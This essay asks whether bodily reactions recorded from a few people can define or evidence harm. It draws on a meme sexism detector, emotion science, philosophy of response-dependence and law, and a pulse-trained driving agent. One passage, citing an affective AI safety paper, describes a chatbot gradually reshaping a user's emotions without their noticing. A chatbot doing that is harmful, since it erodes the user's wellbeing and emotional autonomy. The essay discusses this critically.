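# Whose Bodily Reactions Define Harm: Can Measurements From a Few People Stand for Everyone?

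## How a bodily reaction becomes a verdict of harm

Volunteers look at internet memes, about half of them sexist, while sensors track their gaze, pulse and brain activity. A computer program then uses the recordings, along with each meme's words and picture, to help decide which memes are sexist.

Arcos, Rosso and Gomis-Vicent (2026), in *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes*, built this program with recordings from 16 people. Their work belongs to affective computing, the branch of computer science that tries to recognise emotion from signals such as voice, facial movement, heartbeat or sweat. Some researchers go further and treat the reaction as evidence about whatever provoked it, so that a pattern of reactions counts towards calling a picture or a remark harmful. The organisers of EXIST, a recurring contest in detecting sexism online, added brain, heart-rate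 and gaze recordings to the 2026 edition. *Why EXIST?*, the contest page of the Spanish university UNED, explains that they did so because models that learn only from text and images lack information about how people perceive sexist content.

A bodily reaction here is a measurable change in the body that accompanies an emotional response, such as a faster pulse, sweating or a frown. The people whose reactions set the standard for harm are the calibration population. The standard then applies to many others whose reactions were never measured. Whether the calibration population can represent them depends on how a meme gets its harm score.

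### From event to score

Emotion researchers largely agree on the parts of an emotional episode. *Emotions Represent Evaluative Properties Unconsciously* quotes a list from the psychologists Klaus Scherer and Agnes Moors: appraisal of the situation, preparation for action, physiological response, expressive behaviour and subjective feeling. Appraisal triggers the rest, according to *Understanding the Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Traits*. A harm measure adds an event before this process and a sensor and a rule after it. People can differ at each of the six steps in the resulting chain.

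1. An event occurs. Two people at the same screen may not meet the same event: one of the memes shows a female politician under a Spanish caption about women in power, and a viewer who reads no Spanish sees little more than a photograph.
2. The person appraises the event, judging what it means for his or her own goals and wellbeing. Angkasirisan (2024), in *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding*, describes a study of students facing an exam. Those who saw it as a threat tended to feel anxious, and those who saw it as a challenge felt confident.
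3. The body responds, and its condition at the time matters. Mendes, in *Emotion and the Autonomic Nervous System*, recounts an experiment in which an accomplice insulted people who were either sitting up or lying down. Both groups reported equal anger, yet only the upright group showed the expected shift in activity at the left front of the brain.
4. The person displays something, or holds it back. One employee frowns at a manager's insult while another smiles, following a stricter display rule (a social norm about which emotions to show, to whom and how strongly).
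5. A sensor takes a reading. Skin sensors respond to slight emotional changes, whereas blood pressure moves only when the emotion is fairly intense, so a blood-pressure cuff can miss a mildly upset person and register a furious one.
6. A rule turns readings into a harm score. Suppose the rule flags anything that raises the pulse by ten beats a minute. An offended viewer whose heart speeds up by six beats goes uncounted.

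The chain is a simplification. Some theorists would reject such a neat order, and some sensors skip a step. A skin sensor needs no outward display, though a camera pointed at the face does. A more serious problem is that the chain leaves out the person's own feeling. This matters because feeling and physiology may not rise and fall together. *A Multi-Component Model of Emotion Response Convergence* (Michalska and Díaz, 2025) reports that many studies find weak alignment between them or none. Some researchers expect close alignment only in intense emotion. Angkasirisan likewise describes feelings as fairly coherent with outward expression and less so with physiology. A calm reading is therefore poor grounds for telling someone that a remark did not upset them.

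### Arousal, valence and the sensors

Psychologists often place feelings on two dimensions, valence and arousal. West, Mulligan and Lindquist (2026), in *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, define valence as how pleasant or unpleasant a state is and arousal as how alert or activated the person is. The two can vary separately. *FEEL* (2026), a benchmark for emotion-recognition software, places exhilaration and panic at high arousal and contentment and hopelessness at low arousal, with opposite valence within each pair.

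Most of the usual sensors measure the first half of this description better than the second. A pulse sensor times the gaps between heartbeats. The autonomic nervous system, which runs heart rate, sweating and blood flow without deliberate effort, sets that timing through two branches. The sympathetic branch readies the body for action, and the parasympathetic branch supports rest. A faster pulse can come from more sympathetic activity, less parasympathetic activity, or both. Skin conductance, which measures how easily the skin carries a small electric current, is simpler because only the sympathetic branch drives it. It rises with sweating on the palms and soles. But Michalska and Díaz note that the response is slow, peaking four to six seconds after the trigger.

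Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage changes at the scalp. Analysts usually split the signal into frequency bands and compare each band's strength across conditions. Facial electromyography records electrical activity in the muscles of the face. According to *Read My Face*, researchers most often record the corrugator, which draws the brows into a frown, and the zygomaticus, which pulls the mouth into a smile.

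*Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction* (2025), a survey of the field, links sweat and skin temperature mainly to arousal and muscle signals mainly to valence, and recommends combining them. The systems it describes classify arousal more accurately than valence. One was correct 89.73% of the time for arousal and 63.76% for valence; another reached 80.78% and 73.06%. The lower accuracy on valence is a problem for a harm measure, because a thrilled viewer and a frightened one differ mainly in valence.

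A racing pulse is the clearest example of a bodily reaction that may or may not signal harm. *FEEL*'s verbal description of high arousal links a racing heart to excitement and enthusiasm as well as to anger and nervousness. People even seek out fear because it excites them. *The role of excitement and enjoyment through subjective evaluation of horror film* cites a field study in which haunted-house visitors wore heart-rate monitors and later described their experience. Their enjoyment peaked at a certain rise in arousal, so treating every fear-driven rise as a sign of harm would have flagged people who were enjoying themselves.

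Heart rate does not reliably rise in response to unpleasant material either. In *How Do Amusement, Anger and Fear Influence Heart Rate*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2019) showed participants film clips from a standard Chinese collection. Heart rate was lower during the amusing clips than during the others, but it did not differ significantly between the frightening, angering and neutral clips. In *Psychophysiological Response Patterns to Affective Film Stimuli*, heart rate generally fell below its starting level while people watched. It fell least during exciting sports clips, and was again similar for unpleasant and neutral clips. Heart rate followed valence more than arousal in that experiment, which complicates the usual view of what each sensor measures. Skin conductance did differ between unpleasant and neutral clips, but it also rose during the sports clips.

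Mendes calls a measure sensitive if it responds to small changes in emotion, and specific if it responds to only one or a few mental states. Skin conductance is very sensitive but not at all specific, since it rises in both anger and enthusiasm. Heart rate and skin conductance also change with effort, attention and mind wandering. Context can help rule out some explanations. For example, if a person is waiting for an electric shock, a jump in skin conductance is unlikely to mean happiness. Context helps much less with memes, because most of them are jokes and the reaction could always be amusement.

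Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, use the term "reverse inference" for inferring a hidden state from a sign. It requires a conditional probability, such as p(offended | pulse rises), the probability that a viewer is offended given that their pulse has risen. This is easy to confuse with p(pulse rises | offended), and the two can differ greatly. In an invented example, 10 of 100 memes offend a viewer, whose pulse rises for 8 of those 10 and for 36 of the other 90. Here p(pulse rises | offended) is 80%, but p(offended | pulse rises) is only 8 out of 44, or about 18%.

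Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for inferring what a person feels from their face, and the same logic applies to a pulse. The sign has to appear reliably when the feeling is present, and it has to be specific to that feeling. The finding has to generalise, for instance from the laboratory to ordinary life and from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) populations to small remote communities. Finally, the inference has to be valid, meaning that the sign justifies a conclusion about what the person feels, but studies almost never test this.

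### Two theories of emotion

How much we should expect bodily reactions to generalise depends partly on what an emotion is. Basic emotion theory holds that evolution gave humans a small set of emotions, usually fear, anger, disgust, sadness, happiness and sometimes surprise, each with characteristic bodily and facial signs. According to Emotion Researcher's *Understanding Multimodal Emotional Expressions*, these emotions help people respond to threats and opportunities that mattered for survival, such as an adversary's threat or a child's cry. Supporters accept some variation around a typical pattern, but they attribute larger departures, such as smiling in anger, to something separate from the emotion, such as a display rule or a deliberate effort to hide it.

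Constructed emotion theory, developed by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, denies that anger has a signature of this sort. It holds that the brain constantly predicts what is happening in the body and the world, and makes sense of sensations using concepts learned from experience and culture. "Anger" is then a name for a varied group of episodes. The theory predicts that these episodes will differ between people, and within one person from day to day, whereas the rival theory needs an additional explanation for that variation.

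*The Theory of Constructed Emotion* calls constructionism and basic emotion theory "intrinsically irreconcilable", but the practical gap between them is somewhat narrower. Barrett and colleagues write that few scientists, if any, think every instance of anger is identical, and the dispute is about how much instances vary and why. A calibration population is more likely to stand for everyone under basic emotion theory, because if fear has an inherited bodily pattern, recordings from a few people might capture it. But those recordings still would not show which memes, jokes or insults frighten or anger whom, because that depends on how each person appraises them before the emotion occurs.

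### What it would take for reactions to generalise

Someone who claims that bodily reactions generalise could mean any of several things, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that people rank events alike. If meme A moves one person's pulse more than meme B, it does the same for everyone else, whatever the size of the change. A stronger claim is that people react with equal strength. An experiment by Robert Levenson and colleagues, which Mendes describes, shows how the two can come apart. The team recorded Americans and Minangkabau people of West Sumatra while they arranged their facial muscles into the expressions of five emotions. The patterns were similar; heart rate and finger temperature, for example, were higher for anger than for disgust in both groups. But the American averages for heart rate, finger temperature and pulse timing were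 larger for all five emotions. A threshold set on the Americans would tend to under-count the Minangkabau, even though both groups put anger above disgust. (The participants were posing faces on instruction, so the result concerns emotions and not anyone's ranking of harmful events.)

An engineer can in principle correct for differences in the strength of reactions by comparing each person with their own resting level or by rescaling the readings for each group. These corrections don't work if the same reading means different things in different groups, such as anger in one and amusement in another. Measurement invariance is the condition that a given score means the same thing in every group compared. In its usual statistical form, people in the same underlying state have the same probability of each reading regardless of their group, or p(reading | state, group) = p(reading | state).

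The same reading may not always mean the same thing, even within one person. In *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience*, participants reported their feelings when their heart activity changed substantially without any movement to explain it. Each person showed recurring bodily patterns, but the same pattern accompanied different feelings and emotion words. Asking people to report their emotions can also change their bodily reactions. In an experiment by Karim Kassam and Mendes, angered participants who had to report their emotions showed a larger rise in blood pressure, while those who did not showed a stronger response in the heart itself. Shame produced no such difference. Measurements from laboratory volunteers who report their feelings may therefore be a slightly unreliable guide to the reactions of people who are not asked.

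Even with invariance, a bodily reaction can be a much more reliable sign of offence in one group than in another. Suppose everyone in two groups reacts like the invented viewer, whose pulse rises for 80% of offensive memes and 40% of the rest. In a group that finds 10 memes in 100 offensive, 8 of the 44 rises, or 18%, would be for offensive memes. In a group that finds 40 in 100 offensive, it would be 32 of 56, or 57%.

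### Evidence of harm or definition of harm

All of this concerns whether a reading shows how someone reacted. How that reaction relates to harm is a separate question, and a designer can connect the two in very different ways.

A bodily reaction can serve as evidence of harm. A jump in skin conductance, for example, gives investigators a reason to look for harm, but other facts may show that there was none. Someone may sweat through a vaccination that does them good, or feel relaxed while a swindler empties their savings. When reactions are used this way, investigators can count both kinds of error if they have an independent way to tell who was harmed.

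The reaction can instead define harm, so that harm is whatever produces the specified reaction in the specified people. A sensor may still malfunction, but a correctly recorded reaction of the right kind cannot be a false alarm. Under this definition, the swindler's relaxed victim has not been harmed until the reaction occurs.

Arcos and colleagues mostly treat reactions as evidence. Their program learns to predict labels that human annotators chose by majority vote, and they write that the signals "do not replace human annotations". But they also call the signals "objective", and cite the annotators' frequent disagreement as a reason to record bodily reactions. A pulse measurement is objective in that the number does not depend on who reads it. But the annotators disagreed about what is sexist, and a more accurate pulse sensor would not settle whether a given pulse indicates sexism.

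Whether bodily reactions are treated as evidence of harm or as its definition also changes what it means to pick the wrong calibration population. If reactions are evidence, an unrepresentative group produces a biased instrument, and researchers can discover the bias by comparing its results with harm established in some other way. If reactions define harm, no such independent check exists. Two calibration populations that reacted differently would produce two definitions, and further recordings could not show that either was mistaken.

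## Philosophical accounts of whether reactions can define harm

Philosophers call a property response-dependent when it consists in how certain people would react under certain conditions. Funniness is a plausible example. If a joke would never amuse anyone, it isn't funny, and it makes little sense to suppose that everyone has failed to notice how funny it is. Roundness, by contrast, doesn't depend on reactions, since a plate would be round even if nobody could see or touch it.

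The philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term in 1989, as Pettit (2005) recounts in *Response-Dependence Theories*, for concepts such as red: a tomato is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* gives a general schema for moral properties. A version for harm would run:

X is harmful if and only if group G would react to X with reaction R under conditions C.

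For a sensor-based measure, R might be a jump in skin conductance, and G the calibration population or some larger group that it represents. "If and only if" commits the designer to claiming that everything harmful would produce the reaction and that everything that would produce the reaction is harmful. The swindler's victim feels relaxed today, but he would react if he knew about the theft. Because the definition uses the word "would", it can count him as harmed already if its conditions include knowing the facts.

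Almost anything can go into the schema, including the encyclopedia's absurd example that an action is wrong if and only if J. Edgar Hoover, the long-serving FBI director, would snicker at it first thing in the morning. But the conditions C can't be "whatever conditions make G get the answer right". Otherwise even roundness would qualify, because a perfect detector of roundness would judge a plate to be round exactly when it is. So a designer can't define harm as whatever upsets people who are good at recognising harm, because picking those people requires already knowing what harm is.

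### Whose reactions, and under what conditions

The best-known theories of this kind are about beauty, moral wrongness or value in general, so applying them to harm extends them. G and C differ greatly from one theory to another.

David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), leaves judgments of beauty to a small number of excellent critics. They have good sense, delicate feelings, practice, a wide range of comparison and no prejudice, and their joint verdict is the standard. He illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a cask of wine, and one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. Hume would accept a group as small as 16, since he thought most people unqualified to judge, but he would object if its members were chosen for their willingness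 to wear a sensor rather than for the qualities of a good critic.

Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) relies on an imagined person, the impartial spectator, who understands a situation but has no stake in it. AdamSmithWorks' *The Psychological and Normative Framework of TMS* (2020) interprets this as a modest ideal observer theory, modest because real people can approach the spectator's position by setting their own interests aside. The spectator may feel something the victim does not. In Smith's example, a man who has lost his reason laughs and sings, unaware of his condition, while a bystander who imagines being in his place feels a sorrow that a pulse sensor on the man would not detect.

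In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth described an ideal observer who knows every non-moral fact, imagines every situation vividly, is impartial, consistent and free of non-moral emotions, and is otherwise normal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism*, he arrived at this list by looking at the grounds on which people already dismiss someone's moral verdict, such as ignorance or partiality, and imagining an observer without those faults. He left open whether the observer's reaction is an emotion, so even if researchers could find such an observer, there might be no bodily reaction to measure.

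In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (2009) holds that something is a value exactly when we would be disposed to value it in ideal conditions, which are roughly those of imagining it as fully as possible. For Lewis, valuing something means wanting to want it, which is hard to infer from a pulse. A smoker's heart may speed up at the sight of a cigarette while the smoker wishes the craving would go away. Lewis lists "Who are 'we'?" among the questions that the definition raises. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls it a recurring problem that it is unclear what such a theory should imply if some of us have the disposition and others lack it.

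Jesse Prinz's account is the closest to the view of people who build sensors. He holds that emotions are perceptions of patterns of bodily change, and that a moral judgement consists in an emotion such as anger or shame. A review of his 2007 book *The Emotional Construction of Morals* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his view that moral wrongness is "the property of being the object of disapprobation". An action is wrong if some observer has a lasting disposition to feel disapproving emotions towards it. G can therefore be any ordinary observer, and C requires no special wisdom or impartiality. But Prinz also holds that culture instils these emotional responses and that they vary between cultures. A designer who uses his theory to justify measuring bodies therefore has reason to doubt that the measurements will apply to people raised elsewhere.

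### The case for trusting bodies

The body keeps temperature, blood sugar and blood pressure within limits, mostly without our noticing. The mechanisms that do this evolved because they helped our ancestors survive. We can call the states they maintain the body's values, in the loose sense in which a thermostat has a goal. What people say they want is often a poor guide to these values. A girl with anorexia may insist that she shouldn't eat while her slow heartbeat and low blood pressure show that she is in danger. A newborn, a patient under anaesthetic or a person with advanced dementia may be unable to state any preference. People who can speak may play down an injury out of fear or politeness, as when an employee tells a manager that an insult was fine.

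Another, more theoretical argument starts from Prinz's observation that immoral acts such as lying, hoarding, polluting, molesting and insulting have little in common except that people frown on them. Harms such as a broken arm, a slander and a sexist meme likewise share no obvious physical feature, and a reaction could be what unites them. Defining harm by that reaction would then require no mysterious moral facts and no special faculty for perceiving them.

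The evolutionary argument supports some measurements much better than others. The anorexic girl's heart rhythm shows the condition of her body, and it is dangerous whatever she thinks about food. A viewer's racing pulse at a meme depends on how the viewer appraises it, and evolution does not determine people's appraisal of each caption. The body's values also should not always take priority. A dying patient's body may still struggle for breath after the patient has refused further treatment, but doctors who respect the refusal are not mistaken about what is good for the patient.

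### Actual people or ideal ones

Anyone who wants reactions to define harm has to choose between actual people and improved ones, and both choices cause trouble.

If the reactions of an actual group define harm, that group's peculiarities become the standard. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if wrongness were whatever we are disposed to disapprove of, slavery would become right once we began to approve of it. The more natural description, given by the philosopher C. D. Broad, is that we would have become worse people. Mistakes also become nearly impossible, because if my own approval settles what is right, I can be wrong only by misreading my own attitudes. I would correct such an error through better introspection, or through better sensors if the standard were based on sensor readings.

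If a few people's reactions define harm, what counts as harmful can depend on who happens to be chosen. Suppose harm is whatever raises the pulse of most of 16 particular people, and an insult would raise the pulse of 60% of the wider population. If someone draws the 16 at random, there is about a 28% chance that eight or fewer of them would react, which would make the insult harmless under this definition.

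An account that defines harm by a group's reactions can idealise the group, counting only the reactions its members would have if they were informed, calm and unprejudiced. But the idealisation, rather than the measured reactions, then seems to determine what counts as harm. David Enoch presses this objection. If harm exists independently of reactions, calm and informed observers are preferable because they are more likely to detect it. Someone who thinks that reactions make things harmful can't give that reason, since on their view there is no independent harm to detect. Enoch argues that every other reason for idealising is either arbitrary or relies on independent facts after all.

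Idealising the viewers doesn't always make their bodily reactions redundant. For example, with the meme of the female politician from the contest data, researchers could translate the caption for everyone, explain who the politician is, and only then record their reactions. The briefing doesn't settle whether the meme is sexist, so the recordings still add something. The difficulty is a viewer who understands all of this and is amused because he holds women in contempt. If the researchers keep him, his amusement counts towards the meme being harmless. If they exclude him as prejudiced, they have used a judgement about sexism to choose the people whose reactions are supposed to define it.

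Idealised observers might also disagree with one another. Richard Brandt argued against Firth in 1955 that people begin with different attitudes, which full information may not reconcile. Where ideal observers disagree, the theory implies that there is no fact of the matter. Russ Shafer-Landau adds that observers described without any moral terms might approve of ethnic cleansing, though he admits that he has no conclusive argument that they would. Even if all the observers agreed, we might not care about their verdict. Richard Joyce compares it to learning that drunken Vikings would mock what you are about to do, which you could rationally ignore.

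Hume offers a partial answer to Enoch. People who judge only by their raw feelings constantly contradict each other and find it hard to live together, so they have a practical reason to correct those feelings, whether or not independent moral facts exist. Antti Kauppinen, who wrote the encyclopedia's entries on these topics, develops this into a test, by which the best point of view is the one that most reliably avoids the practical problems that uncorrected attitudes cause. This gives idealisation a purpose, but it also means that researchers would have to show that a harm measure helps people live together, which they cannot do with skin conductance.

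### Replies to the dilemma

One reply fixes the standard to the reactions people actually have now. If a later generation comes to enjoy cruelty, cruelty remains wrong, because our present responses still set the standard. This handles the slavery example for those of us who already disapprove of slavery, but a slave-owning society could have fixed the standard to its own responses in the same way. The reply protects a standard against later corruption but gives no reason to think it was sound to begin with. Under this approach, the reactions of a calibration population recorded in 2026 would become the permanent standard.

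Peter Railton has a different objection, which applies especially to harm. He thinks that what is good or bad for a person depends on how the thing suits that person, much as sweetness depends on the taster. If people's sensibilities change, what is bad for them can change too. Fixing the standard to most people's reactions would also hide individual differences, such as a child's allergy to peanuts that are nourishing for other children.

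Another reply accepts relativism. The designer calls a meme harmful-for-G rather than harmful, and leaves open whether it is harmful for others. This is consistent, and more honest than an unlabelled score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Prinz's own formula lacks such a label, so an act that one observer condemns and another applauds is both wrong and right. Adding the label removes the contradiction, but it also removes most of the disagreement, because two viewers who argue over whether a meme is harmful would each be describing their own group and could both be correct. It also doesn't settle whether a website should keep the meme up or take it down for everyone.

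I think treating reactions as fallible evidence of harm gives up the least of value, and that most working scientists would choose this reply.

 

Gert (2015), in *Moral sentimentalism*, describes theories that use feelings the way an account of heat might use our capacity to feel warmth. The feeling helps us pick out a property outside us, and investigation then shows what that property is and where the feeling misleads. For example, a metal rail feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature because metal draws heat from the hand faster. Pettit develops a similar view of colour, on which "red" may refer to a physical property of surfaces even though people learn the word from how things look.

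This view preserves the ordinary explanation that a remark upset someone because it was harmful. If "harmful" just meant "apt to upset people", that explanation would be close to empty. However, on this view reactions no longer define harm, so someone has to explain what they are evidence of.

### What "normal" means

Many theories refer to normal observers instead of naming a particular group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* describes a view on which to be funny is to amuse normal humans in standard conditions. "Normal" could mean typical, which can be settled by counting, or healthy and in good order, which is partly a value judgment.

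Hume relies on the evaluative meaning. He writes that a man with a fever should not judge flavours and a man with jaundice should not judge colours, because only the "sound" state of a creature supplies a true standard. On this view, the colour of snow would stay the same even if jaundice became widespread. But Hume also allows for differences that are nobody's fault. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and in such cases "we seek in vain for a standard". Averaging people's reactions would hide these differences.

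A test can distinguish a defect in colour vision from a mere difference. People with typical vision can separate red cards from green ones that a colour-blind person confuses, and both groups can confirm the result by measuring the light. No such test shows whether a person who laughs at an insult has a defective sense of humour or a different one. Judgements about what counts as a defect have also changed with moral opinion. The American Psychiatric Association, for example, classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973.

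Even a reliable standard of normality would not determine who is harmed. Under the "eggshell skull" rule in negligence law, a person who carelessly injures someone with an unusually fragile skull is liable for the full injury, even if a typical victim would only have been bruised.

### Strong reactions to things that harm nobody

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. He saw that people could evade this principle by counting their own outrage as an injury. His example is a religious bigot who, when accused of disregarding other people's religious feelings, replies that they disregard his by persisting in their worship. Mill did not consider a believer's feeling for a creed comparable to another person's offence at the believer's holding it, though the offended person's pulse may well be faster.

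The American philosopher Joel Feinberg drew a more precise distinction between harm and offence. In *Harm to Others* (1984) he defined harm, in the sense that matters for criminal law, as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. *Offense to Others* (1985) describes an imaginary bus ride on which other passengers do a series of revolting or embarrassing things without injuring anyone. Feinberg thought the law could sometimes restrict offensive conduct, depending on how intense, lasting and widespread the offence was and how easily people could avoid it. He gave less weight to offence that arose from unusual susceptibility. Bodily recordings might help estimate how intense an offence is, but they would measure harm only when the distress is severe enough to damage a person's interests, as when harassment leaves someone unable to sleep or work.

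In 1957 a British government committee under John Wolfenden recommended legalising private homosexual acts between consenting adult men. The judge Patrick Devlin replied in 1959 that society could punish private immorality if ordinary people felt real disgust and indignation at it. His standard was the reasonable man, whose judgement could be "largely a matter of feeling", and he pictured this man on a jury of twelve people drawn at random. The jury has the same role as the calibration population behind the meme program, but it is smaller.

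H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher, objected that lawmakers should first ask whether the feeling rested on ignorance, superstition or misunderstanding. He also saw no evidence that tolerating private conduct makes societies fall apart. Hart granted that some people would be distressed merely to know what their neighbours did in private, but he argued that punishing the neighbours for that distress would amount to punishing them because others object to how they live. Parliament adopted the committee's recommendation for England and Wales in 1967.

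In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), the American bioethicist Leon Kass opposed human cloning partly because he thought revulsion can express wisdom that people are unable to put into words. He conceded that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept things that once repelled them. But he thought that anyone who needed a complete argument against incest or cannibalism before objecting had lost something important. Kass is right that people often notice something is wrong before they can explain why, and that makes disgust a reason to investigate.

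Martha Nussbaum, in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), argues that disgust is a particularly bad guide for law. Disgust centres on contamination and reminders that humans are animals who decay, and it often persists when the danger has gone. For example, people refuse juice that has touched a sterilised cockroach. Societies have also projected disgust onto groups, including Jews, women, gay men and members of low castes. Anger can be mistaken too, but Nussbaum trusts it more because an angry person typically believes that someone has done wrong or caused damage, and other people can examine that belief. Her argument gives a designer a reason to treat different emotions differently, but a sensor that registers only arousal can't tell them apart.

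Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson offer a more general way to separate a reaction from its object. In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), they distinguish whether an emotion fits its object from whether it is good or useful to feel. Fear fits a dangerous dog but not a harmless one, and terror would be too much for a dog that only nips. A cruel joke may be funny even if it is wrong to laugh at it. A woman may have good reason to suppress her anger at a customer's sexist remark, even though the anger fits the remark.

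If harm depends on whether a reaction is fitting, the schema changes from "G would react with R" to "R is a fitting reaction". A recording shows that a reaction occurred and how strong it was, but whether the reaction fits depends on what the meme means and what it does to people. Critics object that these definitions are uninformative because "fitting" is itself evaluative. Some defenders accept this and claim only to explain how values and reactions are related. This explanation is worthwhile in philosophy but gives little help to an engineer who needs a threshold.

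### Harms that produce no reaction

The schema also has to account for harms that nobody feels. In the essay *Death* (1970), Thomas Nagel considers a man whose friends betray him behind his back while treating him politely to his face. Nagel thinks that discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because betrayal is bad, not the other way round. Someone who believes that only experiences can harm a person will reject this example. Slow poisoning is harder to reject, because a worker can breathe asbestos fibres for years without discomfort and develop a fatal cancer decades later.

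A defender of response-dependence can reply that an informed observer would be alarmed on the worker's behalf, just as Smith's bystander grieves for the man who laughs and sings. This preserves the definition, but the observer would be alarmed only after learning that asbestos causes cancer. Medical research would already have identified the harm, so recording the observer's pulse would add nothing.

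People also adapt to deprivation. The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Among widowers, 48.5% described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although Sen saw no reason to think the widows were healthier. The example is a reason not to rely on self-reports, and a medical examination might well have found illness that the widows did not report. It is a weaker reason to measure emotion instead, because a person who has come to expect hunger may no longer be upset by it.

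*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) defines affective harm as any effect of an AI system on a person's emotions that sets back psychological wellbeing, undermines emotional autonomy, or impairs the ability to regulate emotions or to act as oneself, "whether or not recognized as harmful by the individual". The paper compares one such harm to adaptive preferences, in which people come to endorse what their circumstances have taught them to accept, except that here the change affects feelings directly. For example, after months with an emotionally responsive chatbot, a user may stop caring about things that once mattered to them and feel that their new responses are entirely natural.

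In such a case the harm has altered the reactions that a sensor would record, so a calm reading might be a symptom of the harm. Ifländer and colleagues' definition still allows sensor readings as evidence, since a person could show signs of stress without recognising their cause. But applying the definition requires a view of what wellbeing and emotional autonomy are, and people disagree about both. When victims do not recognise a harm, somebody else has to identify it, and the definition does not specify who should do so.

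## Systems trained on the bodily reactions of a few people

Anyone who builds such a system has to choose whom to record and what the program should predict. In an early example, *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) used the pulses of four people to teach a simulated car to avoid crashes. Their program predicts a sign of stress rather than harm, but it is a simple example of how a few people's reactions can become a machine's standard.

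### A car that learns from a driver's pulse

The car learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually favours those that bring more. The program learns slowly from crashes because the penalty arrives only when the car hits a wall, and it can't easily tell which of its many earlier steering decisions caused the crash. A human driver gets nervous before a crash. When a person is startled or anxious, the body diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, so each pulse beat in the finger becomes smaller. In one of McDuff and Kapoor's recordings, the pulse began to shrink before the driver hit a wall while swerving around another obstacle.

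The drivers were two men and two women aged 31 to 37, all licensed, with 7 to 20 years' experience. Each spent about 20 minutes looking for the exit from a simulated maze of walls and ramps while wearing an optical pulse sensor on one index finger. A neural network then learned to predict the size of the pulse from the view through the windscreen, on a scale from 0 to 1 where low values mean more stress. It gave low values to scenes close to a wall or in a tight turn. After training, the network could predict the reaction from the car's camera images, so nobody needed to wear a sensor.

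McDuff and Kapoor combined this predicted reaction with an ordinary reward for doing the task:

r̂ = λr + (1 − λ)r̃

Here r is the task reward, for instance the car's speed, and r̃ is the predicted pulse size. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each counts. Suppose that driving fast beside a wall has a task reward of 0.8 and a predicted pulse size of 0.2, while driving more slowly in the open has 0.5 and 0.9. With λ at 1, only the task reward counts, so the car drives beside the wall, which scores 0.8 against 0.5. With λ at 0.25, the wall route scores 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35 and the open route scores 0.80, so the car drives more slowly in the open.

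The car had three tasks: keeping up its speed, travelling far from its starting point and reaching a goal. A collision ended the attempt and lost the car 10 points. On all three tasks, cars trained on a suitable mixture learned faster than cars trained on the task reward alone. Values of λ around 0.25 worked best. When the predicted pulse dominated, the car stayed safe by hardly moving. McDuff and Kapoor also tried starting with the pulse alone and reducing its weight after every attempt, so that by the 95th it made up less than 2% of the reward. These cars went longer without crashing than those with λ fixed at 0.25.

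To test whether the network had learned only to measure the distance to the nearest wall, the researchers replaced the predicted pulse with a reward calculated from the exact distance, and the car did worse. They think the network had also learned to detect other dangers, such as turning at high speed.

All of these results used the network trained on a single participant, a 31-year-old man. His pulse was the hardest to predict, with a typical error of 0.189 on the 0-to-1 scale over the last quarter of his drive, compared with 0.100 to 0.116 for the other three drivers. So a rough prediction of one man's stress was enough to help the car, perhaps because nearly everything that stressed him in the maze was also likely to cause a crash.

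McDuff and Kapoor write that the other drivers' models gave similar data, and conclude that the performance generalised across participants. If so, a designer could swap one of the four drivers for another and still get a careful car. That is useful, but it doesn't show that one person's model predicts another person's reactions. The researchers tested each network on later footage from the driver who had trained it, and a combined network on later footage from the same four people. They didn't test any network on an unfamiliar driver, such as a learner who might tense up at corners the four didn't notice, or a rally driver who might enjoy corners that alarmed them.

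People can also easily agree on what counts as bad in the maze, because hitting a wall is bad for every driver. The simulator records each collision regardless of anyone's pulse, so the researchers would have noticed if a network trained on an unusually relaxed driver had produced a car that kept crashing. Sexist memes have no equivalent event that is bad for everyone and can be recorded without relying on people's reactions.

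### What scaling hides

Pulse sensors like this one don't give readings in units that can be compared directly between people. The size of the signal depends on the finger and on how tightly the sensor fits, as well as on the driver's nerves. McDuff and Kapoor therefore rescaled each recording so that it ran from 0 to 1. The usual formula is:

scaled reading = (reading − lowest reading) / (highest reading − lowest reading)

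This step makes recordings easier to combine, but it also discards information. Take three invented drivers at the same sharp corner, with pulse size in arbitrary units:

| Driver | Lowest reading | Highest reading | Reading at the corner | Scaled reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 | 60 | 0.5 |
| B | 80 | 100 | 90 | 0.5 |
| C | 98 | 100 | 99 | 0.5 |

The corner reduced A's pulse by 40% from its highest value, B's by 10% and C's by 1%, yet all three get the same score. C may not have reacted at all, because a change of one or two units could be sensor noise that the formula scales up to look like a full range of emotion.

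A single fright can distort the scale in the other direction. If B hits a wall late in the drive and the reading drops to 20, the score for the earlier corner rises from 0.5 to 0.875, which makes B look almost calm there even though B's reaction to the corner hasn't changed.

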